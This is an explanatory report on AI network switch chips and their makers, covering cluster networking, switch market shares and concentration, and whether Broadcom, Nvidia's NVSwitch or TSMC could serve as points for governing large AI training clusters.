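# Makers of AI network switch chips as a point of governance control

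## What switches do in an AI cluster and what control over their makers would mean

A network switch passes data between the machines plugged into it. Its main part is the switch chip, also called switch silicon or a switch ASIC, which receives data on one port and sends it out on another. Companies train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In most large clusters, these accelerators exchange data through switches, and a few companies design the switch chips.

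That makes the designers a possible point of control, a place in a supply chain where a few actors can grant, limit or refuse something that everyone downstream needs. Governments already treat accelerators this way. Whether they could also limit, monitor or deny large AI clusters through switch makers depends on what switches do, who handles them on the way to a data centre, and what a maker can still influence after the sale.

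### Why accelerators exchange data

No single accelerator can train a large model. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate the hardware needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the accelerators must store the parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and some running records. The total is about 6.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, of which perhaps 80% is usable, so the model needs at least 102 of them to fit in memory. Finishing the training run in 60 days would take far more, about 18,500 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, which is close to the 16,000 or more that Meta reports having used.

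Engineers divide the work among the accelerators in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds its own copy of the model and works on different text, and the groups combine their gradients before the next step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group some of the model's layers, so intermediate results move from group to group. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a single layer. Some models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism puts these on different accelerators and sends each fragment of text to the experts that will process it.

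Xu and colleagues approximate the time of one exchange as T ≈ rα + D/B, where r is the number of rounds of communication, α is the fixed delay in each round, D is the amount of data each accelerator sends and B is the bandwidth available to it. For example, when eight accelerators share a layer of Llama 3.1 by tensor parallelism and process 8,192 text fragments together, the intermediate result is about 268 megabytes. If the accelerators pass pieces of it around a ring until each has the combined result, each one sends 1.75 times that amount, or 470 megabytes. To finish in two milliseconds, each needs 235 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and the exchange recurs in every layer.

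During training, accelerators that finish a step early have to wait for the rest. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes how, in clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators, this synchronisation turns small differences in network service into slower training steps. A poor network therefore wastes accelerators that the owner has already paid for. The network matters much less for running a finished model. Meta serves Llama 3.1 405B from groups of 16 H100s, and such groups can answer users independently of one another. Control over the switches that join thousands of accelerators would therefore restrict large training runs far more than the use of existing models.

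### What a switch does with a packet

The sending machine cuts its data into packets and gives each one a header with its destination address. When a packet arrives, the switch chip reads the header, looks up the address in a table and picks the port that leads towards it. If that port is busy, the packet waits in a small memory called the buffer. In a large cluster, a packet may cross several switches.

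When too many packets need the same port, the buffer fills up, the switch drops packets and the sender has to transmit them again. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) describes a case in which a short burst of local traffic collides with gradients arriving from another data centre. Recovery then takes on the order of a full round trip between the sites.

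The chip needs only a packet's header for ordinary forwarding. It can count packets and bytes and show which ports exchange a lot of data, but these counts do not identify the model being trained or its purpose.

### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

A scale-up network connects the accelerators in one rack or a few racks so closely that they work almost as one machine, with hundreds of gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each accelerator. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks in the Fairwater data centres that hold up to 72 Nvidia GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up link. The switch chip that connects many such links is called NVSwitch.

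The scale-out network joins racks and servers into a cluster. It can connect many thousands of accelerators, but at lower speed. Xu and colleagues give about 100 gigabytes per second for a current high-end port, and several accelerators may have to share one port. Most operators use either Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres, or InfiniBand, a centrally managed technology for supercomputers and AI clusters whose main seller is Nvidia. Microsoft chose Ethernet for Fairwater.

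Distance and extra switches both add delay. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, the delay between racks in the same zone of a data centre is seven times that within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The links between zones also limit capacity, because the accelerators below them could send 2.8 times as much data at once as those links can carry. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the fastest part of the network and use the longer links for data parallelism, which can overlap with computation.

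Scale-across networks join clusters in different buildings or cities. Nvidia promoted the term in August 2025 with an Ethernet product for linking data centres, as insideHPC reported in *The AI Superfactory* (2025). One site has only so much power, cooling and space, so a growing training job has to spread over several, as Nvidia explains in *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories*. Microsoft has built a dedicated optical network that links its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. The boundary between scale-across and scale-out is loose, and Meta, for example, runs neighbouring buildings as a single network.

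Engineers call the networks between accelerators back-end networks, to distinguish them from the front-end networks that carry a data centre's ordinary traffic. Packet switches are not the only way to build back-end networks. Google arranges its TPUs in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, and joins parts of the torus with optical circuit switches, which redirect light without reading packets. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) treats the torus as a common scale-up layout.

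### From chip design to a working switch

Several companies help make a switch before it carries training traffic, starting with the chip designer. Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, designs merchant chips, which any equipment builder can buy, while some other designers keep their chips for their own products. A foundry then manufactures the chip. TSMC in Taiwan made about 95% of Broadcom's wafers in fiscal 2025, according to Medici List, a website with company summaries.

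The equipment builder puts the chip on a circuit board and adds ports, power and cooling. Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, builds switches around Broadcom's chips, and they can run SONiC, an open-source operating system that cloud companies can adapt, as Converge Digest reported in *Celestica launches 102.4 Tbps Tomahawk 6 switches*. Microsoft started SONiC, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The operator, typically a cloud company, is last in the chain. Microsoft is also an operator, and it says it runs SONiC at Fairwater partly to avoid depending on one vendor.

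Information and control are spread along this chain. Broadcom knows how many chips it has sold to Celestica but may not know which data centre receives them. Celestica knows its customer. Only the operator can easily tell which jobs run on the cluster. An operator that has installed its own operating system on the switches also decides most of what they do from day to day. Nvidia fills several of these roles, since it designs accelerators and switch chips, sells complete switches and supplies software for them.

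### What a maker could do

A chip maker's bluntest power is to refuse a sale. A company may do this for its own reasons, but in governance it usually does so because the law bans the sale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites the American export rules of October 2022, which prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. A refusal affects only future purchases, so switches already in a data centre keep running, and a buyer may still find another seller or a middleman.

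A maker can also sell a reduced version of its chip. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the H800, a variant of the H100 with less than half the bandwidth to other accelerators. The Chinese company DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, as Xu and colleagues note. The equivalent for switches would be a switch with fewer or slower ports, and a buyer could make up part of the loss by buying more switches.

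Signed firmware and licence keys would let a maker control how a device behaves after delivery. Firmware is the low-level software that operates a device. A device with signed firmware runs only code that carries a valid cryptographic signature, usually the maker's. The H100, for example, checks its firmware at start-up using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Licence keys control which features a customer can use. Intel, for example, has sold processors with functions that stay locked until the customer pays for them, under the name Intel On Demand.

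A switch maker could in principle use the same methods to cap the number of active ports, or to make a switch stop working when its licence expires. Sastry and colleagues discuss expiring licences for accelerators, as well as limits on how many accelerators may communicate at full speed. They call all these measures highly speculative and warn that attackers could use a remote off-switch against the computing infrastructure that contains it. The commercial examples show that locks exist, but not that a lock would hold against a government that has the hardware and years to work on it.

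Recording and reporting would let a government know what exists while leaving buyers free to build. In October 2023, the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections above 100 gigabits per second. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement applied to those who acquired or owned clusters, so requiring switch chip makers to report would take another instrument, such as a registry of serial numbers and buyers. Ansari considers chip registries feasible in the near term.

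Reports on use are harder to obtain than reports on sales. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even to get the traffic data, a switch maker would need the cooperation of whoever runs the switch, and that operator has no reason to share it unless a contract or law requires it.

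### Four tests for a point of control

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware suits governance for four reasons: large clusters are detectable, owners and sellers can exclude people from using chips, the hardware is easy to quantify, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. They are mainly discussing accelerators and the machines used to make them. Detectability applies poorly to switches, because a switch fits on a rack shelf and can't be detected from outside the building. The rest of their argument yields four tests for a switch maker: few suppliers, no ready substitute, a government with authority over the suppliers, and units that someone can count.

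The number of suppliers matters because a rule on one achieves little if its customers can buy from another, and because a regulator must supervise every supplier. For switches, the relevant suppliers are the chip designers, which can be few even when dozens of brands sell finished switches.

Having few suppliers makes switches a useful control point only if others cannot enter the market quickly. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the most advanced lithography machines for chipmaking, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Besides buying a rival's switch chip, a developer might use a larger number of older switches, adopt a layout that needs no packet switches, or change the training method so that accelerators communicate less. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest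 models are still far bigger, and Kimi K3, a recent open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xu and colleagues. But the start-ups' results mean that the need for fast switches is not fixed.

A monopoly gives a government no control unless the government has legal authority over the company. A company's home country can usually regulate it directly. The country where its chips are made also has some leverage, as does a country with a large market that the company does not want to lose. For a Broadcom chip made by TSMC and sold worldwide, these are different governments, and they may want different things.

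Switch chips are easy to count at the factory because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Estimating a cluster's size from its number of switches is harder. Suppose that every switch has k ports and that the network has two layers, with half the ports of each lower switch connected to accelerators and half to upper switches. If no link is to become a bottleneck, such a network connects at most k²/2 accelerators, one per port, and needs 3k/2 switches to do so. With 64 ports per switch, that is 2,048 accelerators and 96 switches. An operator needs fewer switches for the same number of accelerators if it accepts less bandwidth between the layers, as Meta does between its zones, and more if it gives each accelerator several ports. Sales records would therefore give a range for a cluster's size, but only if they also showed which switches went into back-end networks, because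 the same Ethernet switch can be used in an ordinary data centre.

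## Who supplies AI switches, in shares and in units

Two market-research firms, IDC and Dell'Oro Group, publish most of the available figures on switch sales. IDC's data-centre figures cover Ethernet switches for any purpose, including ordinary front-end traffic. Dell'Oro Group tracks back-end networks separately and also covers InfiniBand. Both firms rank companies by revenue from finished switches, so the rankings show who sold a switch but not who designed its chip.

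### Sales of finished switches

Customers spent $10.0 billion on data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). Nvidia led with $2.1 billion, or 21.5%. Arista, an American switch company, had 20.7%. IDC gives no data-centre share for Cisco, an American network company, but reports that it sold $4.5 billion of Ethernet switches and made 39.5% of that revenue in data centres. That is about $1.8 billion, or 17.8% of the data-centre market. The same calculation gives 2.9% for HPE, an American equipment company.

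That leaves 37% for Huawei, smaller brands and the contract manufacturers that sell directly to cloud companies. The contract manufacturers probably have most of it. Butler and Jirovsky (2025), two IDC analysts, put those manufacturers' direct sales at 30.2% of data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2025, after those sales grew 152% in a year. IDC's later posts omit this figure, so Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, assumed a roughly steady share for the next two quarters.

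In its 2026 post, IDC said Nvidia ranked first for the first time, but IDC (2025) had already ranked it first in the second quarter of 2025, with $2.3 billion in revenue and a 25.9% share. IDC may have revised its older figures, though it mentioned no revision in the 2026 post. Nvidia's lead over Arista in early 2026 was less than one percentage point, or about $80 million, so a single large order could have reversed it.

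In the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro Group ranked Celestica first in sales of back-end Ethernet switches, the kind used in AI clusters, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. Spending on back-end switches exceeded spending on front-end switches for the first time that quarter. Arista ranked third partly because it has deferred much of its AI revenue, to be recorded later. Dell'Oro Group estimated that with the deferred revenue included, Arista would have come very close to Celestica and Nvidia in the first quarter. Cisco gained the most share in both quarters.

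Sales of back-end Ethernet switches more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and Ethernet for scale-up networks entered volume production, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). Scale-up networks had relied mainly on proprietary links such as Nvidia's NVLink, so Ethernet switch makers are entering a part of the cluster where they previously sold little.

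Ethernet rankings understate Nvidia's position because Nvidia is also the main seller of InfiniBand. For 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026) put Ethernet at more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters and attributed nearly half of those Ethernet sales to Nvidia and Celestica combined. If the two companies split their Ethernet sales equally and Nvidia sold nearly all the InfiniBand, Nvidia would have had close to half of all sales, with about a sixth of the total from Ethernet and somewhat less than a third from InfiniBand. Celestica would have had about a sixth.

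### The chips inside the switches

Arista and Celestica rank near the top among AI switch suppliers, but they rely largely on Broadcom for their switch chips. Celestica's new DS6005 switch for AI data centres, for example, has 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) and uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip (ServerNews, *64 порта на 1,6 Тбит/с и СЖО*, 2026). If Broadcom stopped selling chips, both companies would have to redesign most of their products around another supplier's. Nvidia and Cisco design their own chips and use them mainly in their own switches.

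Investors and trade journalists often put Broadcom's share of data-centre switch chips at 80% or more. These estimates are uncertain because they rarely come with a method, and many seem to cover only merchant chips, leaving out those that Nvidia and Cisco make for their own switches.

IDC's equipment figures allow a rough check of Broadcom's share. This assumes that all switches from Arista and the contract manufacturers contain Broadcom chips, and that the contract manufacturers still have the 30.2% share they had in late 2025. On those assumptions, switches with Broadcom chips make up 50.9% of data-centre Ethernet revenue, compared with 21.5% for Nvidia's switches and 17.8% for Cisco's. Excluding Nvidia and Cisco, Broadcom's share would be 84%. So Broadcom could plausibly have 80% or more of the merchant chip market, but about half is a better estimate for the whole market.

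The assumptions could make the result too high or too low. Some contract manufacturers use chips from Marvell or others, which would lower Broadcom's share. But contract manufacturers usually charge less for a switch than brands such as Cisco do, so Broadcom's share of chips is probably higher than its share of revenue.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

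For finished Ethernet switches, the four companies with known shares contribute 1,216 points to the index. The total would stay near 1,220 if many small companies split the other 37% of the market, but could reach about 1,920 if two companies no larger than Nvidia held it. For the chips inside these switches, the index is about 3,400. It would still exceed 2,200 even if a quarter of the switches attributed to Broadcom used other designers' chips.

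Broadcom, Nvidia and Cisco are all American companies, and on these estimates, switches containing their chips bring in about 90% of data-centre Ethernet revenue. The US government could therefore reach most of the market by regulating these three companies.

### A shared dependence on TSMC

Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell compete with one another, but TSMC in Taiwan makes the advanced switch chips for all four. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel offer the manufacturing processes that the newest chips need, and TSMC has by far the most customers for those processes. Moving a finished design to another foundry means redoing much of the engineering, so a designer that lost access to TSMC could not replace it within months.

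If TSMC makes all of Broadcom's, Nvidia's and Cisco's switch chips, its share of this layer is about 90% and the index is above 8,000. These figures are approximate because TSMC's 95% share of Broadcom's wafers is for all Broadcom products, not only switch chips, and because the calculation again uses switch revenue instead of chip counts.

| Layer | Largest shares | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
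| Finished Ethernet switches, all data centres, early 2026 | Nvidia 21.5%, Arista 20.7%, Cisco 17.8% | 1,220 to 1,920 |
| Finished switches for AI clusters, Ethernet and InfiniBand, 2025 | Nvidia nearly 50%, Celestica about 17% | at least 2,600 |
| Chips in data-centre Ethernet switches, early 2026 | Broadcom about 51%, Nvidia 21.5%, Cisco 17.8% | about 3,400 |
| Manufacture of those chips | TSMC about 90% | above 8,000 |

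TSMC scores highest on concentration, but it would be poorly suited to controlling switches. It knows how many wafers Broadcom orders and which design goes on them, but not which equipment builder or data centre will receive the chips. Stopping production of a design would affect every customer at once. TSMC also makes most of the world's AI accelerators, so a government with influence over the company could restrict those directly.

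TSMC's position weakens one argument against control, that a buyer can always turn to another designer. Anything that halted TSMC's production, such as an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, would cut off supply to all the leading designers at once.

### The shortage

With its second-quarter figures, Dell'Oro Group forecast that supply, more than demand, would limit the market for at least another one to two years, until some time in 2027 or 2028. The firm also expects the availability of parts to affect which vendors gain share, and says Ethernet's growing lead is easing the constraint somewhat.

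The shortage extends beyond switch chips. IDC points to memory in particular, and Morgan suspects that higher component prices explain a fair part of the recent revenue growth. Office switches have also become scarcer, and their average price rose 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Market Prices Skyrocket, Driving Campus Switch Market to Growth in 2Q 2026* (2026).

Switch companies respond by ordering far ahead. Converge Digest reported that Arista's chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, put lead times for components at 38 to 52 weeks. By August 2026, Arista had committed to $9.7 billion of purchases over several years, more than three times its second-quarter revenue, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Arista亮丽财报点燃800G交换机投资热潮* (2026). *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (Cooney, 2026) reported that the company's supply pressures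 were beginning to ease. But one company's experience is weak evidence against a forecast for the whole market, particularly when that company has secured so much supply in advance.

The shortage makes a refusal to sell more effective. A buyer that Broadcom or Nvidia turns away will struggle to find another supplier with spare stock, and new customers have to wait behind companies that ordered a year ago. The maker also loses little revenue by refusing, because the next customer in line will take the switches. Both effects will fade as supply recovers, so a policy that depended on them might work in 2027 and fail a few years later.

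### How many chips a cluster needs

Rising prices make revenue a poor guide to the number of switches in use. A government that wanted to register switch chips would need to know how many to expect in a cluster of a given size. That depends mainly on the number of ports per chip, which engineers call the radix (Morgan 2026, *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*).

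The chip in Celestica's DS6005 supports 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s, or 102.4 Tb/s in total, which an operator can also divide into 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A two-layer network without bottlenecks has k²/2 connections for accelerators and uses 3k/2 chips, where k is the number of ports per chip. With 512 ports on each chip with this capacity, the network has 131,072 connections for accelerators and uses 768 chips.

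A single 200 Gb/s connection is slow for a current accelerator. The operator can build four identical copies of the network and connect every accelerator to all four, which gives each accelerator 800 Gb/s. The cluster then has 3,072 switch chips for 131,072 accelerators, or about one chip for every 43 accelerators.

Other designs need more chips. In a two-layer network, each accelerator's connection uses three switch ports, one facing the accelerator and one at each end of the link between the layers. A third layer adds another link, for a total of five ports. If the operator configures the same chips with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, two layers can connect only 8,192 accelerators, so the cluster needs a third layer. Previous-generation chips, which have half the capacity, also require a third layer, even with four parallel copies of the network.

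| Design for 131,072 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each | Layers | Switch chips | Accelerators per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 Tb/s chips with 512 ports, four copies | 2 | 3,072 | 43 |
| 102.4 Tb/s chips with 128 ports, one network | 3 | 5,120 | 26 |
| 51.2 Tb/s chips with 256 ports, four copies | 3 | 10,240 | 13 |

A developer denied the newest generation would therefore need a little over three times as many switch chips. The network would use more power and add some delay, but the developer could still build the cluster. A rule meant to prevent large clusters would have to cover older chips too, and ordinary data centres already contain a great many of those.

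The newest chips look few enough to count at the factory. Shipments of 1.6 Tb/s ports passed one million in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). At 64 ports per chip, a million ports is about 15,600 chips, enough to connect roughly 670,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s in two-layer networks if none of the chips go into scale-up networks.

Tracking switch chips after they leave the factory is harder, because a large cluster needs few of them. At one switch chip per 43 accelerators, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, about the size Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, needs only 375. A smuggler would have to move far fewer switch chips than accelerators, and each switch chip missing from a register could leave 43 accelerators undetected. A register of switch chips would therefore be useful for checking a register of accelerators, but it would be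 a poor replacement for one.

These numbers cover only the scale-out network. Scale-up networks use many more switch chips because they give each accelerator much more bandwidth. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, contains 18 NVSwitch chips, or one for every four GPUs. Each GPU can send 7.2 Tb/s through them, nine times the 800 Gb/s in the example. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 doubles that bandwidth for the same number of GPUs, so it needs 36 chips if each chip carries as much traffic as in the GB200 rack.

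A cluster of 131,072 GPUs in GB200 racks would have about 32,800 NVSwitch chips, more than ten times the 3,072 switch chips in the scale-out network that connects the racks. Nvidia would therefore supply about nine-tenths of the cluster's switch chips even if Broadcom supplied all those in the scale-out network.

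## Nvidia's NVSwitch, a switch sold with the accelerators it connects

Most switch chips in a large cluster of Nvidia racks are NVSwitches, but customers rarely buy them separately. They come on the same circuit board as the GPUs or in the same rack. They are still a large business. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that Nvidia's networking revenue reached $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 162% in a year, and that its finance chief attributed the growth to NVLink in the GB200 and GB300 racks. A government that already regulates Nvidia's GPUs would want to know what regulating the switches too would add.

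### How NVSwitch joins GPUs

Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016 because PCIe, the standard connection between devices in a server, was too slow for AI work. A GPU has a fixed number of links. Without a switch, each GPU in a group of four must divide its links among the other three, so any pair gets only part of the bandwidth. NVSwitch followed in 2018. Every GPU runs all its links to the switch chips and can use its full bandwidth to reach any other GPU, as Nvidia explains in a post on scaling AI inference.

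In a GB200 NVL72 rack, each of the 72 GPUs has 18 links, one to each switch chip. Every chip therefore has 72 ports in use and carries 7.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to Nvidia's slides from an August 2025 talk. Data sent from any GPU to any other crosses only one switch chip. Nvidia's bandwidth figures add both directions together, so its 1,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU means 900 GB/s each way.

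A GPU can read and write another GPU's memory directly over NVLink. The switch chips can also do arithmetic, with circuits that Nvidia calls SHARP. If the switch adds up the contributions of eight GPUs, each GPU sends its data roughly once, instead of the 1.75 times that the ring method needs.

Nvidia calls the set of machines that can communicate over NVLink an NVLink domain. In the first two generations, two boards of eight GPUs could form a domain of 16, but the H100 and B200 boards cannot connect to a second board by NVLink. The GB200 rack increased the domain to 72 GPUs, and Nvidia's roadmap includes domains of up to 1,152 accelerators.

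| System | Largest NVLink domain | Links per GPU | Bandwidth per GPU | All GPUs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 (V100 GPUs) | 16 | 6 | 300 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| HGX A100 | 16 | 12 | 600 GB/s | 9.6 TB/s |
| HGX H100 | 8 | 18 | 900 GB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| HGX B200 | 8 | 18 | 1,800 GB/s | 14.4 TB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 18 | 1,800 GB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 36 | 3,000 to 3,600 GB/s | 216 to 260 TB/s |

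Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. Nvidia's NVLink page lists its bandwidth as 3,600 GB/s per GPU but labels the specifications preliminary, while the rack's product page lists 3,000 GB/s. Even the lower figure would be two-thirds more than the GB200 rack provides.

### What the management software does

NVSwitch chips need software to set up the routes between GPUs, and Nvidia's program for this is Fabric Manager. Nvidia's guide to the program covers two kinds of single server. Nvidia sells DGX servers complete, with Fabric Manager already installed. HGX is a board of GPUs and switches that other companies build into their own servers, and on those servers the customer's administrator has to install and start Fabric Manager.

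At start-up, Fabric Manager checks that the server has a compatible GPU driver and stops if it does not. On servers up to the H100 generation, it then writes the routing tables of the switch chips. From the B200 on, the NVLink Subnet Manager, a program Nvidia adapted from its InfiniBand switches, writes these tables instead. Fabric Manager sets up the routes on the GPU side and works with the driver to initialise the GPUs. After that, it monitors the links for faults. If a link between the two boards of an older 16-GPU server fails badly, Fabric Manager ends every running job and blocks new ones until an administrator resets the hardware.

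In a GB200 rack, the switch chips sit in their own trays, which run an Nvidia operating system called NVOS. When the rack starts, Fabric Manager finds and configures the GPUs and switches. An administrator can change how the GPUs are grouped only after Fabric Manager reports that the set-up is complete. The management software also compares the hardware it finds with an expected layout. Nvidia's partition guide for GB200 racks (2025) lists a missing chassis, a duplicate serial number and an unexpected additional chassis among the errors that keep the software from starting. Nvidia designed these checks to catch installation mistakes, but the same mechanism could enforce a limit on the size of a domain.

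The groups of GPUs are called partitions. GPUs in the same partition can use each other's memory over NVLink, and the routing confines that traffic to the partition. Cloud companies can therefore rent parts of one rack to different customers. A GPU belongs to only one partition at a time. A useful partition can be as small as one GPU or as large as the whole domain.

By default, all the GPUs in a GB200 rack start in one partition. An administrator can change a setting so that no GPU can reach another over NVLink until someone creates partitions. The administrator can define a partition by slots in the rack or by the 64-bit identifiers that GPUs receive at manufacture. If a technician moves a tray to another slot, its GPUs drop out of a slot-based partition but stay in an identifier-based one. Identifiers would suit a rule about particular GPUs, since moving them around the rack would not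 lift the restriction.

### Which parts an outsider can check

Attestation lets someone check which firmware a device is running without trusting its owner. A security chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a secret key. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a reference value from Nvidia.

Nvidia's attestation documents for an NVLink switch tray list the firmware of the NVSwitch chips, the board's management controller and a programmable support chip, along with the start-up code of the tray's processor. A separate security chip covers the programs that load NVOS. In the Vera Rubin generation, the switch chip itself supports attestation, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia also runs an online service that checks attestation evidence. Confident Security, which runs AI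 models privately for customers, has published software that sends this service evidence from GPUs and older NVSwitches, according to *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*.

The security chips do not sign partition settings, so a rack with all 72 GPUs joined and a rack split into nine groups of eight would give the same evidence if they ran the same firmware. An inspector who wanted proof of the grouping would need Nvidia to add those settings to what the chips sign. Attestation also detects altered firmware but does not stop an owner from running it. To prevent that, the switch would have to reject firmware without a valid signature, as the H100 GPU does.

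### What Nvidia and the operator can limit today

The operator has most of the day-to-day control. Its administrator can split a rack into partitions, rejoin them or cut all NVLink traffic with commands to the management software or to NVOS on the switch. Changing partitions interrupts running work, so Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* advises operators to schedule a maintenance window. The management software can also list every GPU in the domain with its identifier, location and partition, but that list goes to the operator.

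Nvidia exercises control when it designs and sells the product, by deciding how many GPUs a board or rack can connect and how many links each GPU has. The A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China under US export limits, use the same Fabric Manager instructions as the A100 and H100, except that the number of NVLinks may differ. Nvidia can still change its software and firmware after the sale, but an owner can decline an update.

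Partitions are therefore useful for governance only where the operator cooperates. A cloud company could give new customers eight GPUs and require an identity check before connecting all 72 for them, and it could do this today without Nvidia's help. Partitions do little to stop an operator that wants to evade a limit, because the operator administers them.

### NVLink Fusion and its terms

Until 2025, no other company's accelerator could connect to an NVLink network, so NVSwitch was useful only to buyers of Nvidia's GPUs. That year, Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies' chips use NVLink. Under the original terms, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion*, a customer could combine its own CPU with Nvidia's GPUs, or its own accelerator with Nvidia's CPUs, but could not replace both. ServeTheHome judged this to be a licensing restriction with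 no technical basis, because the CPU plays no part in NVLink traffic between accelerators.

Nvidia also kept the design of NVLink to itself. It supplies customers with a chiplet, a small chip that they package with their own accelerator. The chiplet connects to the accelerator through UCIe, an open standard, and to NVSwitch through NVLink.

By December 2025, Nvidia had dropped the rule against replacing both chips. In its post on scaling inference, it offers custom processors and custom accelerators together. That month, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that its Trainium4 accelerator would use NVLink Fusion. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* pointed out that Nvidia could now sell chiplets and switches into racks with no Nvidia processor, GPU or network card. In its post on the AWS deal, Nvidia describes switch trays that connect up to 72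 custom accelerators and says customers can use as much or as little of the platform as they like.

A company can buy NVSwitch without buying Nvidia's GPUs, but only for accelerators that contain Nvidia's chiplet. In the custom rack shown on Nvidia's slides, the processor, accelerator, network card and scale-out switch can all come from other companies, but the NVLink switch is still Nvidia's.

A deal with Marvell might loosen Nvidia's hold on the supply of NVSwitch. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in Marvell, and in a joint announcement Marvell (2026) promised custom accelerators and scale-up networking compatible with NVLink Fusion. If this networking included a switch chip, NVSwitch would have a second supplier. That seems unlikely for now, because the announcement lists the NVLink interconnect among the parts Nvidia will provide.

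The list of partners has grown quickly:

- **Cloud companies and operators:** AWS, which plans to support NVLink Fusion from Trainium4 onwards, and SK Telecom in South Korea.
- **Companies that design accelerators for others:** MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip and GUC. MediaTek will offer NVLink Fusion to cloud companies and developers of frontier models, as Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia and MediaTek build AI edge-to-cloud platforms*, reported, and Nvidia is investing $3.5 billion in it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*.
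- **Makers of processors:** Fujitsu, Qualcomm, Arm and Intel.
- **Accelerator start-ups:** d-Matrix, whose financial terms are secret according to ServerNews, and Rebellions in South Korea.

Intel, Broadcom and AMD were absent from the launch of NVLink Fusion. Alcorn noted in *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* that all three belonged to the group behind UALink, a rival open standard. By August 2026, Nvidia was quoting an Intel executive in support of NVLink Fusion.

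### Applying the four tests

NVSwitch does well on three of the four tests. Nvidia is its only supplier, and the US government has direct authority over Nvidia. The chips are also easy to count. Each Nvidia system has a fixed ratio of NVSwitches to GPUs. The GB200 NVL72 has one for every four GPUs, while the GB200 NVL36x2, which spreads 72 GPUs over two racks, has one for every two. NVSwitches have no use in an ordinary data centre, so counting them gives a much better estimate of a cluster's size than counting Ethernet switches, provided the inspector knows which systems the cluster uses.

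No other switch can replace NVSwitch for connecting Nvidia's GPUs over NVLink, but developers have alternatives. They can connect eight-GPU servers through Ethernet or InfiniBand, rent Google's TPUs, or choose an accelerator with another scale-up network. AWS could have used Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet switch chip, in its Trainium4 racks. Nvidia says in *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* that data takes three times as long to travel between accelerators over off-the-shelf Ethernet, but it is comparing its own product with its competitors'.

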